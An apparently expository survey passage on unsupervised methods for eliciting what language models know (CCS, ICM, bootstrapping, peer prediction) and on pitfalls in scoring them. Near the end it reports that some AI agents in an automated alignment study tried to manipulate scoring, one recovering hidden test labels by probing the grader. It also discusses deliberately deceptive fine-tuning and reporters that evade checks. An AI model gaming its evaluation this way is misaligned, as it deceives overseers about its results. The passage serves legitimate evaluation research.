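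A third difference may be more useful for testing than for training. The honest reporter depends on how the prediction model represents the diamond, while the simulator depends only on how the model represents the actions and the footage. If a tester could change the model's internal representation of the diamond's location without changing the predicted footage, the honest reporter's answer should change and the simulator's should not. Christiano and colleagues discuss a related idea as a training penalty, and object that a reporter could learn to recognise the original model and give nonsensical answers whenever it had been altered. A reporter would be less likely to learn this if the check were kept out of training. But the tester would first have to find the part of the model that represents the diamond's location, and would need examples with known answers to confirm that it was the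 right part.

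## The unsupervised methods being tested

Without reference answers, a researcher has to rely on some property that correct answers share. Contrast-consistent search, from 2022, uses the rule that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values, and looks for a pattern in the model's activations that fits this rule. Internal Coherence Maximization, from 2025, relies on correct labels being predictable from one another, and works from the model's outputs. Bootstrapped few-shot prompting is a related method that needs less compute and uses the model's own answers as examples when prompting it for more.

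### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which applies to any question with two mutually exclusive answers. The researcher writes out each question twice, once with each answer. For the review "I loved this movie", both texts ask whether the review is positive or negative, but one ends with "positive" and the other with "negative". The two texts, x⁺ and x⁻, form a contrast pair.

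The model reads both texts, and the researcher records its activations at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of each. Call these φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻). They differ because the texts end in different words, and also because one text is true and the other false. To remove the effect of the final word, the researcher takes the average μ⁺ of the activations for all the x⁺ texts and the average μ⁻ for all the x⁻ texts, and subtracts each from its own group:

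φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺ and φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻

Both groups now average zero, so their final words no longer separate them into two clusters. The difference due to truth should remain if x⁺ is true for some questions and false for others.

A probe then turns the activations for a text into a probability that the text is true:

p(x) = σ(θ · φ̃(x) + b)

Here θ is a list of weights, b is a single number, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training looks for the θ and b that minimise this loss, averaged over all pairs:

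L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by assigning 0.5 to everything, so the second term, the confidence loss, is low only when one of the two probabilities is close to zero. Setting both probabilities to zero every time would minimize the confidence loss, but the consistency loss rules that out.

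| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

Burns and colleagues train the probe ten times, each from a random starting point and for 1,000 passes over the data, and keep the version with the lowest loss. To answer a new question, they average p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) and choose the first answer if the average is above 0.5.

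However, the loss does not determine which end of the scale means "true". If the researcher reverses the sign of θ and b, every probability p becomes 1 − p. A probe that gave 0.9 and 0.1 now gives 0.1 and 0.9, and its loss is the same. CCS therefore sorts the answers into two groups without identifying which group is true. Burns and colleagues tried both assignments and reported the better accuracy, a comparison that requires reference answers.

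The CCS paper also describes a way to tell which group is true without using labels. Suppose CCS puts "cats are mammals" and "22 + 59 = 237" in opposite groups. If the grouping is right, exactly one of the statements is true, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement. The group that CCS puts this combined statement in is therefore the false one. This works only if the model can also evaluate combined statements.

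A simpler variant needs no loss function. The researcher takes the difference φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻) for every pair, finds the first principal component, which is the direction along which these differences vary most, and projects each difference onto it. Pairs on one side of zero get one answer and pairs on the other side get the opposite answer. In the original experiments, this variant averaged 70.1% accuracy, close to the 71.2% of CCS. So in those datasets truth was often one of the largest differences between the two texts, which made it easy to find.

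Those experiments used ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions, with equal numbers of each answer. The averages cover five models, among them GPT-J and T5, which are far weaker than current ones. The models were 67.2% accurate when asked directly, with the threshold adjusted so that half the answers fell on each side. A probe trained on reference answers was 83.7% accurate. CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between these figures.

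One experiment tried to separate a model's output from its knowledge. Burns and colleagues put absurd answers before each question, such as the claim that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggests that CCS can recover an answer when the output is unreliable. But most of the other models hardly reacted to the absurd answers, and putting correct answers there instead had similar effects. The drop may have come from the unusual prompt rather than from the model imitating falsehoods.

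CCS also requires that a model actually judge a statement's truth while processing it, not just that it be able to. Otherwise, the activations will contain nothing for the probe to find. Burns and colleagues say it is unclear when this condition holds.

### Later work on the probes

Two later papers offer ways to check a CCS probe. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) restates the search as an eigenproblem, a standard linear algebra calculation that yields a set of directions and a number for each. The numbers indicate how well the contrast pairs isolate a single feature. Much of the variation in CCS's performance comes from datasets whose pairs do not isolate exactly one feature. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) negates statements and measures whether the probe's answers remain consistent. Neither check rules out that a probe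 tracks human beliefs, because those also reverse when a statement is negated.

Canavan and colleagues tried to make probes more robust. In one version, they add together 128 or 256 probes that point in random directions, one at a time, first reversing any probe that agrees with the current total on half the examples or fewer. In another, they train a single probe on the CCS loss for the unlabelled task plus an ordinary supervised loss for an easy task, judging which of two numbers is larger. The easy task should steer the probe away from features that are consistent but irrelevant, and it determines which end of the scale means "true". Because this version needs some reference answers, it combines unsupervised elicitation with easy-to-hard generalization.

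### Internal Coherence Maximization

Many features besides truth reverse when a statement is negated, so negation alone is a weak guide to truth. Wen and colleagues therefore set a stronger requirement in Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which is that each label should be predictable from all the others. Each example is a short text, such as a maths problem and a proposed solution, followed by the words "I think this Claim is". The label is the next word, "True" or "False".

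To measure how predictable a label is, the researcher puts all the other examples and their labels into the prompt, adds the example in question, and reads off the probability that the base model gives to its label. Mutual predictability is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities:

P(D) = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other examples in D with their labels)

D is the labelled set, xᵢ is the text of example i and yᵢ is its label. Every term is zero or negative, and the sum is close to zero when the labels follow a pattern the model recognises, such as correct solutions being labelled True.

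Labelling every example True is also an easy pattern to recognise. To discourage this, the researcher specifies which labels contradict each other. Two different answers to the same maths problem cannot both be correct, for instance, and response A cannot be better than response B while B is better than A. The penalty I(D) counts the contradictory pairs of labels in the set. The overall score is

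U(D) = αP(D) − I(D)

where α sets the weight of predictability against contradictions. Wen and colleagues start with α = 50 and lower it to 20 or 30 if the search is rejecting too many labels.

They illustrate the score with four statements about harmlessness. Statement 1 is that lying is more harmless than honesty, and statement 2 is the reverse. Statement 3 is that hacking unit tests, the small automatic checks on a program, is more harmless than writing correct code, and statement 4 is the reverse. Statements 1 and 2 must have different labels, and so must 3 and 4. Suppose the model assigns each label the probability shown below when given the other three.

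| Labels of statements 1 to 4 | Probability of each label | 50 × P(D) | Contradictory pairs | U(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.9 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.7 | −71.3 | 0 | −71.3 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.5 | −138.6 | 0 | −138.6 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −10.3 | 2 | −12.3 |

Of the three labellings without contradictions, the best one counts honesty and correct code as harmless. These two judgements fit the same concept of harmlessness, so each helps predict the other. The labelling that counts honesty and hacked tests as harmless fits no obvious concept, so its labels predict each other poorly. Reversing every label in the best labelling gives a set that is also coherent, but it conflicts with what the model has learned about the words "harmless" and "True". ICM can therefore tell true from false in cases where the CCS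 loss is the same for both.

With these numbers, though, the all-True labelling scores higher than any other. At α = 50, a contradiction lowers U(D) only as much as a drop of 0.02 in the sum of log-probabilities does. Wen and colleagues found that maximising U(D) left many contradictions in practice, so their search also removes them directly.

### The search for labels

With 2,000 examples there are far too many possible labellings to try them all. ICM builds one up gradually:

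1. Pick a few examples at random, typically eight, give them random labels, and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another example, which may already have a label. Unlabelled examples with a logical connection to labelled ones are much likelier choices.
3. Give the example whichever label the model finds most probable in light of the others.
4. If this creates a contradiction, try every consistent combination of labels for the two examples involved, and adopt the best one if it improves U(D).
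5. Calculate Δ, the new value of U(D) minus the old one. If Δ is positive, keep the change. Otherwise keep it with probability exp(Δ/T), and undo it if it fails that draw.
6. Return to step 2.

T is a temperature that falls as the search goes on. At step n it is 10 / (1 + 0.99 log n), with a minimum of 0.01. A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being kept at the first step and about a 2% chance at the thousandth. This technique, simulated annealing, allows the search to abandon a poor early labelling, then later reject most changes that lower the score. The repair in step 4 also helps, because a correct new label can overturn wrong labels already in the set. When Wen and colleagues deliberately made all the initial labels wrong, final accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately.

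The search took between 2.0 and 3.9 steps per example on the three main benchmarks. The finished labels can then serve as examples in a prompt or as data for fine-tuning (further training the model on a particular task).

### Results on standard benchmarks

The main results come from Llama 3.1 base models, with 8 billion parameters for the maths task and 70 billion for the other two. The ICM and comparison columns give accuracy after fine-tuning.

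| Task | Training and test examples | ICM | Comparison | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 2,560 and 2,971 | 77.0% | 78.1%, reference answers | 67.0% |
| Judging answers that reflect misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 2,560 and 1,000 | 90.9% | 92.0%, reference answers | 63.0% |
| Choosing the better assistant response (Alpaca) | 2,048 and 933 | 68.0% | 65.5%, human labels | 53.0% |

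On maths and TruthfulQA, ICM came within 1.1 percentage points of the ceiling, which is the score of the same model trained with reference answers. On Alpaca, the score from training on human labels is not a ceiling, because those labels were noisy. ICM beat CCS by 10 to 28 points, even though the CCS figures use the best layer and the better of the two signs. It also beat fine-tuning on labels from GPT-4o, a much more heavily trained assistant, by 9 points on TruthfulQA and by 2 or 3 on the other two tasks.

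Without the contradiction penalty, the search on Alpaca almost always ended up giving every example the same label. On TruthfulQA, removing the penalty had only a moderate effect. Wen and colleagues conclude that mutual predictability accounts for most of the method's performance.

They also compared ICM's labels with equally accurate labels whose errors were scattered at random. ICM's labels worked substantially better as examples in a prompt. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) found the same when the correct answer is what a particular group of people thinks. Prompts with ICM's labels predicted the majority views of different countries with 71.7% accuracy, against 71.2% for prompts with the real survey answers. For American political groups, the figures were 81.9% and 81.0%. Equally accurate labels with random errors did about eight points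 worse than ICM's on both surveys. A model apparently learns more from examples that fit a single concept it recognises, even if some of them are wrong.

ICM's search recovered Democratic opinion when the prompt described Democrats, so coherent labels aren't necessarily true. ICM also needs a capable enough model. With the small OLMo-3-7B, using ICM's examples led to worse performance than using no examples on three of four datasets. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) applied ICM to moral judgements and found that fine-tuning on its labels generally matched or exceeded fine-tuning on human labels, but sometimes fell short.

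### ICM at larger scale

The basic algorithm has to fit every labelled example into one prompt, which is impossible when each example is thousands of tokens long. For larger jobs, Wen and colleagues divide the examples into groups. They fine-tune a copy of the model on all the groups but one, then use that copy to relabel the remaining group. After doing this for each group, they repeat the process with the new labels. Where labels conflict, they keep the one the model is most confident about and change the rest to agree with it.

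They used this version to train an assistant from the base model of Claude 4 Sonnet. ICM labelled which response in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest. They used those labels to train a reward model, which then scored the assistant's responses during reinforcement learning. They trained a second assistant the same way, but with human labels of the quality Anthropic uses for its products. The two scored about the same on average, though the unsupervised one did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary by Wen, Ankner and colleagues on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, describes a similar experiment with the smaller Haiku 3.5, in which the unsupervised assistant outperformed the human-supervised one.

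A direct test of the reward models was less favourable to ICM. With Claude 4 Sonnet, a reward model trained using ICM on 5,000 unlabelled pairs beat one trained on 512 human labels by 6% on average, but lost to one trained on 5,000 human labels. On two difficult test sets, most of the reward models scored close to chance, while the Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels scored 66%. Either those labels taught the model something new, or they brought out an existing ability that ICM had not.

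### Bootstrapped few-shot prompting

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, asked which parts of ICM were necessary, and found that a much simpler procedure did nearly as well. A few-shot prompt shows the model several worked examples before the question, while a zero-shot prompt shows it none. In bootstrapping, the examples come from the model itself:

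1. Take a random batch of unlabelled examples and get the model's zero-shot predictions for them.
2. For each example in a new batch, build a prompt from eight examples in the first batch, four that the model labelled True and four that it labelled False. Record the model's predictions.
3. Use the new predictions as examples in longer prompts, with up to 128 examples, to answer the test questions.

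The researcher makes a prediction by comparing the probabilities the model gives to "True" and "False" as the next word. For fine-tuning, Shrivastava and colleagues used prompts with 32 examples in the last round. They trained the model on the resulting labels for 512 examples at a time, and used the updated model to label the next 512.

The procedure can improve on its starting point because even imperfect examples make the task clearer to a base model. The model then makes more accurate predictions, which serve as better examples in the next round. On the maths task, accuracy took at least two rounds to improve much, while on TruthfulQA it improved every round. The procedure had little room to improve accuracy on Alpaca, because the model did about as well with randomly labelled examples as with correct ones.

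Shrivastava and colleagues also tested two refinements. In one, only the 64 most confident True predictions and the 64 most confident False predictions, out of 512 in total, become examples for the next round. This helped on TruthfulQA after one round but made little difference after two. The other, consistent bootstrapping, removes contradictions after every round. For a maths problem with several proposed solutions, the researcher marks the highest-scoring solution True, along with any others that reach the same number, and marks the rest False. If the model rates every solution as more likely false than true, the researcher marks them all False.

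Consistent bootstrapping closed 83 to 100% of the gap between zero-shot accuracy and accuracy when prompted with many reference answers. With fine-tuning, it closed 91 to 99% of the gap between the model before fine-tuning and one fine-tuned on reference answers. These figures are for training sets about the size Wen and colleagues used, and they raise doubts about how hard those benchmarks are.

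Bootstrapping also takes far less computation than ICM. Each step of ICM re-evaluates every label already in the set, so the computation grows with the square of the number of examples, while for bootstrapping it grows in proportion to that number. With Llama 3.1 70B, ICM took hours to label 256 examples on four high-end processors, while bootstrapping with prompts of up to 128 examples labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes. Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM's published results. Canavan and colleagues used bootstrapping instead of ICM when they built harder tests.

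### Why coherent answers might be correct

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail et al., 2026) offers a theory of why these methods work. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of their joint probability under the model. The joint probability is the probability of the first answer, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. The paper argues that bootstrapping approximately maximises coherence, and that ICM maximises a variant that uses the probability of each answer given all the others.

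The variant matters because ICM's mutual predictability score measures how well the labels support one another, but not how plausible the whole set was to begin with. Suppose a model is certain that two statements are either both true or both false, and gives "both false" a probability of 0.9. The joint probability favours "both false" by nine to one. Mutual predictability favours neither, because in both cases each label follows with certainty from the other, so the sum of log-probabilities is zero, the highest possible score. Leaving out the plausibility of the whole set also helps to explain why ICM can collapse into labelling everything the same way.

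Qiu and colleagues propose to maximise the joint probability itself with Gibbs sampling. The researcher picks one question, samples a new answer from the model's probabilities given all the other current answers, and repeats this many times. Under mild conditions, most of the sets of answers this process eventually produces are highly coherent.

The main theorem covers cases where some correct labels are available and coherence helps the model generalize from them. It shows that, among methods that prefer answers the model can describe compactly, the best guarantee on worst-case accuracy comes from using the model that most closely approximates the process that generates the correct answers. For purely unsupervised use, there is a conjecture but no proof. In both cases, success depends on how well the pretrained model approximates that process. A good approximation is plausible for school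 maths, since the training text contains a great deal of correct arithmetic, but much less certain for questions that people get wrong in a consistent way.

### Peer prediction as a training method

Peer prediction, which scores an answer by how well it helps to predict other answers, can train a model as well as rank several. In the version in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, several models, the participants, answer the same question. A separate and possibly much weaker model, the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer is, first alone and then after seeing another participant's answer. The participant whose answer the expert saw, called the source, receives

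log p(target's answer | source's answer) − log p(target's answer)

summed over all targets and experts. If the expert gives the target's answer a probability of 0.2 alone and 0.6 after seeing the source's, the source earns log 3, or about 1.1. An answer that makes the target's harder to predict earns a negative score. The method depends on an asymmetry of knowledge: someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, but someone who got it wrong can't easily guess the right answer.

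To test this as a training method, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones, using 120,000 pairs and no reference answers. The questions came from a pool of about 37,000 in 85 subject areas. The only expert was a model with 135 million parameters, about one-sixtieth the size of the model being trained. The second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the direct judgements of a 7-billion-parameter model.

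This is a form of elicitation, because the deceptive training had presumably hidden the model's knowledge rather than erased it, and the tiny expert could hardly have taught it the answers. But peer prediction training had little effect on an ordinary Llama model. The experiment therefore shows that peer prediction can restore honest answers, but not that it can draw out knowledge an ordinary model doesn't already report.

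The participants were four copies of the same model, and only one was instructed to deceive, so honest answers were in the majority. The supporting theorem shows that each participant does best by being honest if the others are honest too and all share the same expectations about how answers relate to one another. A second theorem relaxes the requirement of shared expectations by using many participants and experts. Neither theorem covers participants who coordinate. If all of them swapped true and false in the same way, and the experts learned to expect it, their answers would predict one another just as well as honest ones.

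## What a score means: baselines, ceilings and hidden use of answers

Researchers usually summarise an unsupervised method's success as the share of a gap that it closes. The gap runs from a baseline, the model's score without the method, to the ceiling, its score when trained or prompted with reference answers. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which studied strong models trained on labels from weaker ones, calls this share the performance gap recovered (PGR):

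PGR = (method − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

A method has a PGR of 0 if it does no better than the baseline and 1 if it matches the ceiling. PGR depends as much on the baseline and the ceiling as on the method, as these invented scores show.

| Situation | Baseline | Method | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original comparison | 60% | 75% | 80% | 0.75 |
| A trivial trick lifts the baseline | 70% | 75% | 80% | 0.50 |
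| More labels lift the ceiling | 60% | 75% | 90% | 0.50 |
| A narrow gap | 78% | 79% | 80% | 0.50 |

The method scores 75% in each of the first three rows. A one-point error in measuring the method's accuracy changes PGR by 0.05 in the first row but by 0.5 in the last, so PGR means little when the gap is small.

The choice of baseline matters in published results too. Burns and colleagues measured an average zero-shot accuracy of 62.8%, which a threshold adjustment raised to 67.2%. CCS has a PGR of 0.40 against the first figure and 0.24 against the second. Burns and colleagues mainly compared CCS with the second, harder baseline. For one model, RoBERTa, CCS scored below that baseline, which gives a PGR of −0.14. For another, T0, the baseline and the ceiling were both 90.5%, so PGR is undefined. T0 had already been trained on nine of the ten datasets, and they left it out of their averages.

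PGR figures from weak-to-strong work and unsupervised elicitation may not be comparable, because the baselines usually differ. In weak-to-strong work, including *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the baseline is the accuracy of the weaker model that supplies the labels. In unsupervised elicitation, it is usually the model's own zero-shot accuracy.

### How much a trivial method achieves

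ICM's main results look excellent on this measure. Wen and colleagues report zero-shot scores of about 48% for checking maths solutions and 60% for TruthfulQA. With fine-tuning on reference answers as the ceiling, ICM's PGR is 0.96 on maths and 0.97 on TruthfulQA.

In January 2026, Shrivastava and colleagues tested how well much simpler methods worked on the same datasets. The simplest was to put examples in the prompt and label them at random, half True and half False, so that the labels contained no information about which answers were correct. Two such examples still closed 53 to 93% of the gap between zero-shot accuracy and accuracy with many correctly labelled examples. When the researchers fine-tuned models on the labels this method produced, they closed 62 to 96% of the gap to fine-tuning on reference answers.

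On Alpaca, a single randomly labelled example brought the model within one point of its score with correctly labelled prompts. On maths, four randomly labelled examples raised accuracy by about 10 points, to 61%, and adding more did not help. Correct labels raised it to about 68%, so random labels achieved roughly 60% of that gain. On TruthfulQA, four randomly labelled examples added about 13 points.

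Random labels help because the examples still show a base model the task and the answer format. So a large part of the original gap came from the model failing to recognise the task, and had little to do with hidden knowledge. If a trivial method closes a share r of the gap, a method with a PGR of p closes (p − r) / (1 − r) of the remaining gap. For a method with a PGR of 0.95, that is 0.89 if r is 0.53, but only 0.29 if r is 0.93.

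A trailing space in Wen and colleagues' prompts also lowered the baseline. Llama's vocabulary attaches a space to the start of the next word, so in its training text a separate space mostly comes before a number. After "The capital of France is" and an extra space, the model may continue with a distance in kilometres instead of "Paris". Removing the space improved zero-shot accuracy slightly and accuracy with random labels by more. The space may have lowered ICM's scores too, but Shrivastava and colleagues could not check this because they could not rerun ICM successfully.

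They also tested which parts of ICM were useful. Fine-tuning on the model's zero-shot labels, with contradictions removed, worked nearly as well as fine-tuning on reference answers for Alpaca and maths, but not for TruthfulQA. Combining this with bootstrapping gave the 83 to 100% recovery described earlier. Wen and colleagues had considered mutual predictability the main reason for ICM's success. None of these methods maximises it directly, although bootstrapping may increase it indirectly.

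In a comment on Wen and colleagues' announcement, Fabien Roger, who co-wrote both studies, reported that a probe based on the same idea closed almost the whole gap on several standard datasets using only 100 training examples. He later added that CCS did about as well and that he had become more sceptical of the role of mutual predictability. The results of both studies suggest that truth is easy to find in these datasets, so a high score on them is weak evidence for any particular method.

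Low baselines have caused similar problems in research on reinforcement learning. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers, three of which rewarded a model for its own confidence. Most of the seven papers reported an accuracy for the starting model that was well below what other researchers had measured. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the benchmark MATH-500, for example, one paper reported 49%, while three others had found about 64%. Some models were less accurate after training than their starting models were when measured correctly.

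A reader of the LessWrong version, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, objected that better test settings might raise the scores before and after training by the same amount. Chandak and colleagues agreed that the best check would be to retest every model in the same way, but said the trained models were not available, as far as they knew. Their analysis therefore shows only that the papers had not established gains beyond what better prompts and settings alone could achieve, not that the training failed.

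### What the ceiling measures

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* describes the ceiling as, intuitively, "everything the strong model knows". That is accurate only if training on reference answers brings out all the relevant knowledge and adds none, and neither condition is guaranteed.

A ceiling can be too low if the researcher's way of using the labels doesn't bring out everything the model knows. On a selection of language tasks in the same study, a linear probe trained on reference answers averaged 72%, while fine-tuning the whole model on reference answers averaged 82%. A method that scored 72% on the same model and tasks would match the first ceiling but fall ten points short of the second.

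The ceiling can also be too high if the labels teach the model something new. The ICM experiments used training sets of about 2,000 examples, though far more labelled examples were available for maths and Alpaca. When Shrivastava and colleagues used about 30,000, accuracy after fine-tuning on reference answers rose by about 10 points on both. Most of the unsupervised methods they tried did not improve with the extra data, and some collapsed to 50–55% accuracy within one or two passes over it. Labelling all the examples once, instead of relabelling them during training, prevented the collapse but brought no improvement over the small training sets. They did not test ICM at this size.

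*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He et al., 2026) found a similar limit in reinforcement learning. Rewards from a model's own outputs were useful for training on small datasets but did not keep working at larger scale.

Shrivastava and colleagues think that the larger sets of reference answers probably taught the models something new. If so, the higher ceiling does not measure what the models knew beforehand, and we should not expect an unsupervised method to reach it. The models may instead have already had the knowledge, and 2,000 labels were too few to bring all of it out. In that case, the unsupervised methods missed about 10 points of real knowledge.

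The scores are compatible with both explanations, and *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that a gain in performance is not enough to tell which is correct. Donoway and colleagues' excess description length, which measures how much information passes from the labels into the model, could help because all 30,000 examples have reference answers.

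The near-perfect PGRs show only that unsupervised methods can match supervision with a couple of thousand correct labels on these tasks. It is still unclear whether the methods recover all of the model's knowledge of the tasks.

Changes to a method can also affect the ceiling. In one experiment, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* first trained the strong model to predict the text of the conversations it would later judge, without using preference labels. This would also help a model trained on reference answers, so the researchers gave the ceiling model the same extra training. Otherwise, the improvement in PGR would have included a gain available to both models. With the adjusted ceiling, PGR still rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points.

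### Choosing a sign or a layer

A researcher can train a method without reference answers and still use them to make choices that affect the result. The simplest example is choosing the sign of a CCS probe, which determines which end of its scale means "true". *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) states that it uses whichever sign is more accurate on the test set, and *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) also chooses the sign by accuracy. Canavan and colleagues choose the sign that gives the higher AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random true item above a random false one. They also used reference answers to choose a layer, taking activations from the one where CCS did best on the ordinary maths dataset.

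The sign is only one bit of information, but a probe that is 71% accurate with the right sign is 29% accurate with the wrong one. Burns and colleagues proposed a method for finding the sign from combined statements, which would avoid this use of answers, but later researchers have mostly continued to choose the sign by accuracy.

Picking the better result also makes useless probes look slightly useful. On 100 balanced test questions, probes with random answers average 50% accuracy. If the tester always reports the better of the two signs, the average rises to about 54%. If the tester also picks the best of ten independent probes, such as one from each of ten layers, the average rises to about 59%. The effect shrinks with more questions and cannot explain accuracies of 80 or 90%, but it could account for much of a small lead over a baseline.

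This kind of selection can help a baseline rather than the method a paper proposes. It helped CCS in the comparison with ICM, which makes ICM's lead more convincing.

### Choosing when to stop

A model's accuracy can rise and then fall during training, and a researcher who can see the reference answers may stop at the peak. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* measured the gain from doing this. On language tasks, it raised PGR by 15 percentage points compared with training to the end, and by 10 points compared with using the weaker model's labels to decide when to stop. On the task of predicting which chatbot responses people prefer, the gain was about 5 points. The researchers call using the reference answers this way "cheating" and do not count it as a valid method.

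Some theoretical results also depend on stopping training early. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves that, when training data is abundant, a strong model can do better than its weak supervisor if training stops at the right time. In the experiments, the strong model's accuracy often fell after this point, sometimes to the supervisor's level or below. With less data, early stopping was not strictly necessary.

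ICM has the same problem. Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published code with settings that Wen and colleagues confirmed matched the originals. On Alpaca, the accuracy of ICM's labels rose to about 75%, then collapsed to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. On the author-gender task, it reached about 65% and gradually fell to about 60%. Other researchers told them of similar difficulties. A tester could have used reference answers to stop the Alpaca run near 75%, but a user with a question nobody can answer could not have identified the peak.

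These failures don't show that the original results were wrong. One of the original authors reproduced them with separately written code on a different model, the base model of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Mahbub, Pei and Feng later got good results from ICM on political and national opinion. But if the published code and settings can give 46% in one run, ICM is less dependable than its average scores suggest. A user would want to know how often it fails and whether a failure can be detected without the reference answers.

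Researchers can tune many choices, including when to stop training, by repeatedly checking scores. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* acknowledges that its researchers compared their methods with reference answers many times during development. To limit the effect on their results, they kept their largest model, GPT-4, and about half the language tasks out of this process. Such precautions are more important when research is automated. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that some of the AI agents that raised PGR from 0.23 to 0.97 in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* tried to manipulate the scoring. One recovered test labels by submitting different answers and watching the response.

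### Answers hidden in the consistency rules

ICM's rule about contradictory labels needs no reference answers on Alpaca. For TruthfulQA, Wen and colleagues describe the rule as "two different answers cannot both be true", but Shrivastava and colleagues report that the experiments grouped answers by their reference labels. Any two answers to a question had to get the same label if their reference labels matched, and opposite labels if they did not.

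One TruthfulQA question asks for the biggest city in Europe that does not host its country's government. Four of the answers are London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, and the rule required them all to have the same label. At most one city can be the biggest, so anyone who knows the four share a label can infer that they are all false without knowing anything about European cities.

The rule also lets a model's judgment of an easy answer decide its judgment of harder ones. If the model is sure that Rome is wrong, it must reject the other three as well, even if it has no idea about Saint Petersburg. This leak affects both ICM and the consistent bootstrapping that Shrivastava and colleagues tested, since they kept the same rule for comparison. The leak probably does not explain all of ICM's success on TruthfulQA, because removing the contradiction penalty had only a moderate effect there.

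Test sets with equal numbers of true and false answers are another, less obvious source of information. Burns and colleagues used the reference labels to balance their datasets, and their adjusted baseline assumes this balance. The bootstrapping prompts also contain equal numbers of True and False examples. A user with unlabelled questions would have to guess the proportion of true answers.

### Test questions in the training text

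Pretraining can expose a model to the test questions and their answers. A method may then bring out a memorised answer instead of an ability to solve the problem. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) investigated this after Qwen models improved at maths with rewards unrelated to correctness. The researchers found evidence that MATH-500 problems were in Qwen2.5's training text. They then generated new arithmetic problems. On these, correct rewards produced steady improvement, while random and incorrect rewards did not.

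*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) compared MATH-500 with LiveMathBench, a benchmark it treats as free of leaked questions. On LiveMathBench, training with uninformative rewards improved accuracy only slightly. The model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, which suggests that it had learned to lay out its solutions better rather than to recall answers. Qwen3-8B showed the same memorisation pattern as the older Qwen model, while Llama and OLMo did not.

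Memorisation cannot explain every surprising gain, since some of the OLMo snapshots Mao and colleagues trained also improved with random rewards. They argue that researchers should separate remembering an answer from learning how to answer. The difference is crucial for a test of superhuman knowledge, because a memorised answer to a published question is usually one that a person wrote down.

Wen and colleagues offer four reasons to think that memorised test questions do not explain ICM's results:

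- The Llama base models score close to chance zero-shot.
- The maths and TruthfulQA tasks have a different format from the original data.
- Most of the experiments use Llama, which does not share Qwen's known problem.
- The data for the Claude 4 Sonnet assistant was not in that model's pretraining text.

The third reason is fairly strong, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* supports it. The first is weak, because a low zero-shot score is weak evidence of what the model has memorised. Random labels alone raise accuracy by about 10 points or more on maths and TruthfulQA, so a low score may only mean that the model has not recognised the task.

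Wen and colleagues, who write that their results at first seemed "clearly too good to be true", also took precautions against accidentally training on the labels. They reran the experiment on several datasets and copied the data into a new file without labels before running the search again. The independent replication on Haiku was a third check. These steps make a simple programming error unlikely. However, deleting the labels would not necessarily have removed the leak in TruthfulQA, because the search still needs information about which answers belong together.

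### Who grades the grader?

A chat assistant's responses have no simple answer key, so a test's result depends on who or what scores them. Wen and colleagues faced this problem with their two Claude 4 Sonnet assistants, one trained with ICM's labels and the other with human labels.

A reward model was trained on each set of labels, then used to train one assistant over 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning on a mix of maths, coding and instruction-following tasks. Both assistants then answered prompts from RewardBench, a benchmark designed for reward models, and Claude 4 Opus's production-grade reward model scored their responses.

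These scores were about the same for the two assistants, though the unsupervised one learned about 2.5 times as fast on chat. Wen and colleagues suspect that it did worse on maths and code because the human labels were better for tasks with clear answers.

The result shows that training without human labels can produce an assistant that a strong reward model rates about as highly as one trained with them. This is useful when human labels are scarce or expensive. But the score comes from a third model, the Opus reward model. If that model learned from human judgements, as production reward models normally do, its scores have the same limit as an answer key supplied by people, and cannot show that the unsupervised assistant has gone beyond human judgement.

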